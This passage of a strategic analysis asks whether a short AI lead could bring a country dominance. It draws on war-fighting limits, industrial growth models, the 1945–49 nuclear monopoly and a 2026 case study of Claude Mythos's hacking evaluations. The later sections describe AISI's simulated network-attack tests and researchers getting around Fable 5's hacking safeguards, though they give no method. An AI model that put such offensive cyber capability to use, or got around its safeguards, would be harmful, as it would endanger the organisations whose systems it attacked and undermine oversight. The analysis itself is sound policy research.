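Defenders also protect themselves physically by dispersing, hiding, and giving up ground to gain time, while heavy firepower destroys any force that gathers in one place to break through. Weisiger accepts that an AI could work out how to get through such defences with the fewest losses, but he expects those losses would still be heavy. He thinks AI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin at hacking. Even then, it would have no reliable way into a system disconnected from every network.

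The advantage of speed has different limits. Drone swarms could overwhelm a local defence by acting faster than any human, but in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Equipment doesn't last long against an equally strong enemy, so an army that relied on AI would need constant replacements, and the output of its factories would limit how fast it could fight.

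These are strong objections to the idea of AI commanding today's weapons brilliantly, but weaker ones to Aschenbrenner's main claim that AI would invent weapons nobody has prepared for. Weisiger himself says the gap between armies that use AI well and armies unready for modern battle would grow. A defender can adapt to a new weapon only if it survives the first attack, and jamming was possible in Ukraine partly because both sides understood radio.

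The two writers disagree most directly about nuclear weapons. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike, because hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them and one surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make finding them easier than hiding them.

Even then, the attacker would need an extraordinarily reliable missile defence. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%. Against 300 nuclear missiles, a defence with that interception rate would let three through on average, and the chance of at least one getting through would be about 95%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300, a defence could let through only about one missile in 2,850.

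Aschenbrenner's plan has several layers, which considerably improves the odds of stopping every missile. If sabotage disabled 99% of the missiles before launch and interceptors independently stopped 99% of the rest, the chance of any getting through would fall to about 3%. But the layers might not be independent, since a rival that discovered the sabotage could fire everything at once or move its weapons. The attacker also could never rehearse against the real target, so its government would have to rely on its AI's estimate of that 3%, and could lose several cities if the estimate were wrong.

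Victory in battle might not bring political control. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, though it did not lack military strength. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robotic police that a dictator could use to control his own population, and an occupier might use them too. Without them, the leading country could defeat an army but be unable to govern the defeated country, which is one way a power vacuum could arise.

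### Factories that build factories

Producing weapons in large numbers requires factories, which take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse say power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years. Their quickest example, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months.

They expect this obstacle to shrink during what they call an industrial explosion. Today, adding machines eventually requires adding workers. If robots could do nearly all skilled physical work, they could mine the materials, make the parts and assemble more robots and factories, so industry could keep doubling without more people. Growth would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first generation of robots.

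In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories need two years to build an equal number of new ones, and their owners devote three-quarters of capacity to doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. In another example, a robot that works around the clock might replace about five workers, each earning $50,000 a year, while the best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. Even after running costs, the robot would pay for itself in under six months, so its owner could double the number of robots in that time if factories could supply them. As evidence that much faster growth is physically possible, they mention that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, though they don't claim that industry will match this.

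A lead of months gives only a small advantage in this kind of growth. If the number of robots doubles every six months, a country that starts four months earlier has about 1.6 times as many as an otherwise identical rival. If it doubles every two and a half years, the country has 10% more. In both cases, a rival that began with twice as many factories would still be ahead, and China's existing industry could give it that head start. For a four-month lead to become a hundredfold advantage, industry would have to double every 18 days.

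If the number of robots doubles every six months, a two-year lead gives the leader 16 times as many robots as its rival. The industrial explosion therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim about leads of a couple of years much better than his claim about leads of months.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

A short head start could still lead to dominance if the gap kept growing for years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models when this would happen. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time, whatever policies it tries. The model assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, works reliably and stays under control.

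The model has a leading and a following economy, and it tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware available to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and imitation counteract this by closing the gaps.

In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in deployment (both as logarithms), then once the initial head start is over

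dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

Here a and d (the coefficient of z) are the rates at which each gap grows or fades by itself. The coefficient b is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and c is how strongly better technology widens use. The gaps close only if a + d is below zero and a × d is greater than b × c.

In Sytsma's example of AI progress stalling, both gaps fade at 25% a year and the links between them are weak, with b at 0.05 and c at 0.1. The follower catches up because the product of the fade rates, 0.0625, is greater than the product of b and c, 0.005. In another example, the gaps fade at 20% a year, but b and c are both 0.9. The products are now 0.04 and 0.81, so the leader pulls away even though its technology keeps leaking to its rival. In an intelligence explosion, the value of a becomes positive because a lead in AI produces a bigger lead in AI. The condition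 for catching up then can't hold, because d is always negative in the study.

Scarce hardware keeps the leader from deploying AI as widely as it wants, but the follower won't necessarily catch up. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage can hurt the follower more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years, drawing the other values at random from wide ranges. The ranges in the table cover both fast and slow investment.

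| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold in 20 years | 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

These figures are shares of the simulations, not probabilities. Sytsma lets the parameter *a* range from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so about 63% of the simulations include an intelligence explosion from the outset. The gap is bound to widen in those simulations, and they account for 96% of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma acknowledges that the values for how much deployment improves the technology have no empirical basis.

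The length of the head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, but a longer one makes an extreme gap more common. This supports the idea that a three-month lead could become permanent, but it is much weaker support for the idea that the leader would dominate within months. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. In many other simulations the lead was growing but small, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

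Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower reacts once the leader is five times as rich. The more effective response restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand. Its strong form prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped more than acting forcefully later.

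The model keeps a and the other rates fixed for 20 years, so an acceleration never stops once it starts. If imitation became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a finite size, though Sytsma thinks that size could be very large. He also leaves out alliances and doesn't try to show that economic dominance would lead to military or political dominance. A country a hundred times richer than its rivals could probably achieve both, but getting that rich would take years, and its rivals would see it happening.

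### What would have to exist within months

To turn its lead into dominance within months, the leader would need a weapon that it could make with existing equipment and trust without long testing. Hacking fits best because it needs no new factories. But to be decisive, it would have to disable enough of every rival's forces at once, including systems cut off from outside networks and nuclear weapons that crews could fire without a network connection. It would also have to keep those forces disabled until the leader had forced a settlement.

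Drones need relatively little industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. An AI that could design a reliable drone that existing electronics factories could build might avoid the slow early years of an industrial explosion. The drones would still have to reach their targets, and an attack on leaders would not by itself stop a nuclear force that had orders to retaliate.

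A disarming strike could happen quickly if AI could find submarines by analysing data that satellites and sensors already collect. If finding them required a new network of sensors across the oceans, the leader would have to build and test that network first.

Building time matters less than how long the leader has a weapon to itself. If a follower is four months behind on the same path and has equal factories, it gets each weapon four months after the leader, whether the weapon takes a week or five years to build. The leader would have to use the weapon and win within those four months, or stop its rival from finishing its own.

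## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Its monopoly lasted just over four years, far longer than the lead of a few months in Aschenbrenner's most extreme case. In that time the American government did not impose its terms on the Soviet Union or attack it to keep the monopoly.

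### A small stockpile

For most of the period the United States had very few bombs. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column gives a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs built | Official total | Explosive power in megatons | Higher count |
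|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Each official total equals the previous year's total plus the bombs built that year, minus those retired, so these appear to be year-end counts. The 170 for 1949 therefore includes bombs built after the Soviet test. At the end of 1947, when the monopoly was more than half over, the official total was 13.

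Even those 13 bombs were not ready for use. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), the armed forces had no teams to assemble them and thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. When President Truman learned this in 1947, someone in the room remembered him looking "grim and gray". Senator Brien McMahon, who had written most of the country's atomic energy law, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (*U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, less than six months before the monopoly ended.

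Delivering the bombs was also difficult. The B-29 bomber carried only one at a time (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India. But after 1945 the United States sent no nuclear weapons abroad until April 1951, so crews would first have had to move the bombs overseas.

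### What the bombs could do

American planners didn't expect these bombs to win a war by themselves. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that they saw atomic bombing as a more powerful version of the air campaigns against Germany and Japan. In successive plans, they mainly targeted Soviet industry, such as oil refineries and aircraft factories, and regarded civilian suffering as an added benefit.

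In May 1949 the Harmon Report, a study by a military committee, estimated the effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. At the end of 1948 the United States did not have enough atomic bombs to drop one on each city. The report concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. It still recommended the bomb as the only way to do serious damage quickly.

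Meanwhile the Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan approved in December 1949 by the American military chiefs, who assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet advance. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, build up their forces, and fight their way back into Europe, much as they had against Germany. The surviving evidence on Soviet planning is fragmentary, but Soviet commanders seem to have expected a similar war. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate severely against an attack even before it had nuclear weapons.

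Bombs that could destroy a country within hours came later. A hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, more than three times the yield of the whole American stockpile at the end of 1949. By 1954 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too.

### Pressure on Stalin

The United States used the bomb in one war. In Holloway's view, Truman bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki mainly to make Japan surrender, though he also thought the bomb would help him in dealing with Stalin. Japan surrendered within days of the second bombing. But it was already losing badly, so this success is weak evidence of how the bomb would have worked against a strong opponent.

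Stalin took the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union. Two weeks later he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. He decided that any concession would invite more American pressure, and adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". When the allied foreign ministers met in London that September, the Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise, but the Soviets took a harder line.

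The United States next tried to negotiate. In June 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put the world's atomic resources, including the American bombs, under an independent international authority. The talks deadlocked over verification, and even years of monopoly did not enable the United States to make the Soviet Union accept its terms. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme, while the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb after handing theirs over.

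In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, although it was still more than a year from testing a bomb. In July Truman sent B-29s to Europe. Holloway considers this the most open use of the bomb in American diplomacy during these years, though the aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly didn't prevent the blockade, though fear of the bomb may have kept Stalin from attacking the supply flights.

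### What the monopoly did achieve

America's alliances are the best evidence that the monopoly mattered. Holloway argues that the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to make security commitments, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, in which the United States promised to help defend Western Europe. American planners didn't believe the Western armies could hold the continent, so the promise was credible largely because the Soviet government would have to expect atomic attacks on its cities if it invaded.

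Holloway also thinks the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious, even as it made Stalin less willing to compromise. Both can be true, since a government can refuse every demand and still avoid starting a war. The monopoly thus did much more to help the United States protect its allies than to change what the Soviet Union did in territory it already controlled. The capability still gave the United States real power, and the alliance has outlasted the monopoly by more than 75 years.

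### Using the bomb before the monopoly lapsed

Some people argued that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb and that a war after that would be far worse, so the United States should force a confrontation first. Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* found that the philosopher publicly supported a form of preventive war in the early postwar years. Many commentators have read his position as an attempt to force the Soviet Union into a world government. The study *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes similar reasoning to Winston Churchill.

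The idea also had support inside the American military. In December 1947 a board that had studied atomic tests in the Pacific reported that the country should be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these passages when they sent the report to the White House, so that Truman could consider the change in policy. General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, had argued that an enemy committed an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States, which would make an attack on that force an act of defence.

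Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. When Anderson recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described preventive war as a live issue only for a small but earnest minority of Americans.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that the main reason for American restraint was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war. It also mentions diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting seem safer. But until 1949 the practical arguments also favoured restraint. The president had a few dozen bombs, and his own experts had told him they wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union, which was reason enough not to attack even without moral objections.

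The Korean War is better evidence of restraint, because by then the United States had far more bombs. It had 299 at the end of 1950 and 438 a year later, while the Soviet Union had only a handful it could deliver. According to Holloway, Truman still did not seriously consider using them in Korea. He did not want to use such a weapon again. His officials also found few good targets in Korea, worried that bombing China would widen the war, and faced strong opposition from allies.

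### A test four years early

American intelligence analysts expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, further analysis had led them to a more precise but less accurate forecast, with mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

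The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union had too little good ore for a large programme, and they didn't know about usable deposits in the Urals. They trusted the surveys despite having evidence that should have raised doubts. A chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was producing 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. That was enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year at the time.

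They also used the American project as a timetable. The Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb was possible, and they had help from spies. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the test, says espionage saved them a year or two. Without it, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors, and its scientists tested their bomb 20 months later than their government had planned.

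On 3 September an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. After scientists confirmed that the debris came from a nuclear explosion, Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

The error mattered because the American stockpile was growing quickly. If the Soviet test had come in mid-1953, the United States would already have had roughly a thousand bombs. American leaders who expected several more years of monopoly had less reason to hurry to build bombs or to use them.

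Historians disagree about how much the end of the monopoly changed. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, since Stalin had material for only three bombs by the end of 1949. The timing favours Holloway, because the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack almost four weeks after the first Soviet test, and Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950. The test had a clearer effect in Washington, where it helped to prompt NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 that called for a rapid military build-up.

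### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear monopoly could lead us to underestimate the advantage of an AI lead. AI might help the leading country build better AI and so extend its lead, which atomic bombs could not do for the United States. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, not much less than the length of the monopoly.

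Software is also much easier to reproduce than bombs. The United States built only four bombs in 1947, whereas a company that finished an AI system could start as many copies as its chips allowed that same day. A shortage of weapons would therefore protect the leader's rivals far less than it protected the Soviet Union, at least against hacking.

A government with a lead in AI might also show less restraint. By the early 1950s politicians saw the atomic bomb as a separate category of weapon, and anyone who used it would have crossed an obvious line. There is no such line between using an AI system to search a rival's networks for weaknesses and using it to quietly disable those networks. A government could therefore use its advantage in small steps, some of which its rival might not notice.

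In other ways the comparison makes an AI lead look more secure than it would be. Soviet spies shortened a long industrial project by a year or two, but someone who stole a finished AI model could skip the equivalent of the mining and reactor construction. An AI lead that looked like four years could end in an afternoon. The leader might not find out, because the theft would leave nothing like the radioactive debris over the Pacific that revealed the first Soviet test.

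AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. The American government commissioned the bomb, owned every one and decided who could see the designs, whereas private companies build today's most capable AI systems and sell access to them, including to foreigners. Several companies have systems close to the most capable. A government that wanted a monopoly would first have to take control of its own country's AI companies. It would also have trouble separating military AI from civilian AI. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear facilities are visible and have a narrow purpose, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. The inspection problem that defeated the Baruch Plan would therefore be harder to solve for AI.

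Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI may affect stability more than its capabilities. The B-29s of 1948 served a political purpose although they could not have dropped an atomic bomb. If rivals overestimated a country's small lead in AI, that country might likewise gain influence, or it might provoke them into a crash programme as the United States provoked Stalin.

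The American monopoly is strong evidence that a country needs more than sole possession of a revolutionary weapon to dominate its rivals. The United States lacked enough bombs, the means to deliver them and the will to use them. But the case can't rule out dominance by a country that had all three. American leaders built bombs slowly for most of the period and never tried to conquer the Soviet Union, so nobody knows what a more ruthless government with a thousand bombs could have achieved.

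The case provides no evidence on whether AI capability will jump. The bomb's enormous power came from the physics of nuclear fission, and human scientists and factory workers produced every later improvement.

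## Claude Mythos in 2026 as a test of what a capability lead confers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The American government had owned every bomb in its nuclear monopoly, but in this case a private company had to decide who could use the model. Two months later, the US government overrode Anthropic's decision about the model's successor.

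### A model for selected defenders

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Under a scheme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

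According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without finding the flaw. The programs' maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement. Anthropic withheld details of many others until someone could fix them, so outsiders could not check the total.

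A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as formidable, and governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had run the same kinds of hacking test on AI models since 2023, received early access to Mythos.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed a large improvement. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

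An increase from no completed attacks to three in ten looks more abrupt than an increase from 16 steps to 22. Small gains in reliability can greatly increase how often a model completes a long task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had to succeed at each in turn, it would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%.

AISI's longer record also suggests that progress had sped up. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

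The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no human defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it initial access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Alarm in April, an executive order in June

Central bankers and finance officials gathered in Washington that month for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, a think tank, writes that they brought up Mythos in private as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt. He names none of them, so this is one well-placed observer's impression. Kempe considered Mythos a more important geopolitical warning than the war around Iran, because he expected power to shift towards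 whoever exploited AI first. He also reports that a senior American official told him OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. It instructs federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

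Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. According to TechTarget, a reported draft had set the review period at 90 days. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the administration withdrew an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing.

Eight weeks is quick for a government to make new policy on such an unfamiliar technology. But if AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, eight weeks would bring as much progress as about a year and a half does now.

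### The claim about classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An essay in Persuasion presents Rudd as confirming this, but the quotation is Warner's account of what Rudd told him.

Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the remark to an internal exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

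SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports a more modest version, which an unnamed official gave the Associated Press. According to the official, the model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The intelligence agencies had agreed to the test. Mythos therefore probably helped American testers find flaws in sensitive systems quickly, but nobody has shown that a foreign attacker could have used it to take over those systems.

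### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a successor on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both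 models off that night for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts conflict on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld little that foreigners couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

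The government's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

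Politics may also have influenced the order. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. The order is therefore uncertain evidence of how Washington would treat another company with an equally capable model.

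On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company had trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government testing.

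Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied and called the restriction a short-term step. Officials were in practice influencing which customers could use the newest models of two leading companies, less than four weeks after an executive order that explicitly avoided mandatory licensing.

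### Who could defend themselves

Anthropic's lead let it choose which banks, software firms and infrastructure operators could search their systems with the best available tool while everyone else had to wait, a power that companies rarely have. In June that power passed to the Commerce Department within hours.

American allies had little say in either decision. AISI had been testing Anthropic's models for the British government, but Straight Arrow lists it among the foreign bodies that lost access to Mythos under the order. American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. A foreign hospital or power company that wanted to use Mythos 5 therefore depended on both Anthropic and the US government.

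This dependence had limits. OpenBSD and Linux, for example, run on computers worldwide, so a fix made with an American partner's help also protects foreigners who install it. Other companies' models could also do some of the same work. The restrictions mattered most for software an organisation had written for itself, because no Glasswing partner was likely to check it.

The letter of 12 June is strong evidence against the idea that a company with a leading AI system would automatically escape its government's control. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. Its offices, staff and customers were within reach of American law, and its model could not protect it from any of the penalties for breaking that law. There is also no sign that having the model gave Anthropic a reason to defy the government.

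But this was an easy test of state authority. Anthropic wanted to remain a lawful business, and its model ran on computers it could switch off. The government could not have recalled a model people had already downloaded, and it would have had more trouble with a company outside its jurisdiction. The government also had no procedure for the case and improvised one from trade law.

By October, Anthropic had made access broader and more routine by expanding a programme for security professionals. They apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, and the company still decides who qualifies.

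### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI caught up with the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks. In results that AISI published in May, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as Mythos Preview in April. AISI dates both models' large jumps in hacking ability to April.

By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few to measure precisely how it compared with GPT-5.5 on the first network. If the two models had been equally good at it, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The result on the second network is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead, although OpenAI had reached the position Anthropic held in April.

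Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models of similar ability and puts them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The website Signal and Syntax reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind on a broad set of tests. Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind overall.

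| Model that followed | What it matched | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | First version of Mythos Preview on the 32-step network | AISI | Weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 on the 32-step network | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 overall | CAISI | About 6 months |

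The lag was longer on the 32-step network than on short tasks. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. An open model can be close to the frontier at finding a single flaw but much further behind at carrying out a long attack.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models. A difference in testing may explain this more dramatic claim. The companies tested security investigation and finding vulnerabilities, whereas AISI also tested whether a model could sustain an attack across a whole network.

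Neither Chinese model matched Mythos Preview, so these figures don't show how long Anthropic's lead over open models lasted. If the usual lag of 4 to 7 months applied, an open model as good as the first Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns that it can't predict this from its results, because the two Chinese models had matched only systems from before the April jump.

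Cheap models could make up for some of the lag. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if the model sometimes got past the hard steps.

Restricting access may have kept some rivals behind for longer. Graphistry suspects, but has not proved, that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which outsiders could use. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Copying Mythos Preview this way would be much harder, because only selected organisations could send it questions. But OpenAI built its own equivalent despite the secrecy, because it had the researchers and chips to do so.

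Leads in general ability have been short too. The top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. The 90-day review in the draft executive order would have lasted almost twice as long as the average lead. A government could therefore decide which company was ahead by delaying one company's model for that long.

These measurements begin when outsiders can test a model. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it, so its lead may have begun earlier than the measurements show. OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, and the real gap could therefore have been longer or shorter than the published dates suggest.

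### A short lead in other hands

Anthropic chose to reveal what its model could do and help others repair the flaws it found. A government with the same model could have said nothing, and for a few weeks it might have known about thousands of weaknesses in the world's most widely used software while its rivals knew about none. It could have spied on those rivals or set up hidden access to their networks for later use. This is the best reason to take a lead of weeks seriously, because hidden access could have remained useful after other countries had models just as good.

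Even then, the government would have been far from a decisive strategic advantage, because AISI's tests give no evidence that Mythos could disable well-defended military systems. Using the weaknesses would also have risked exposing them. Once a victim discovers an attack and patches the weakness, the attacker can no longer get in that way, even if no rival has built a comparable model.

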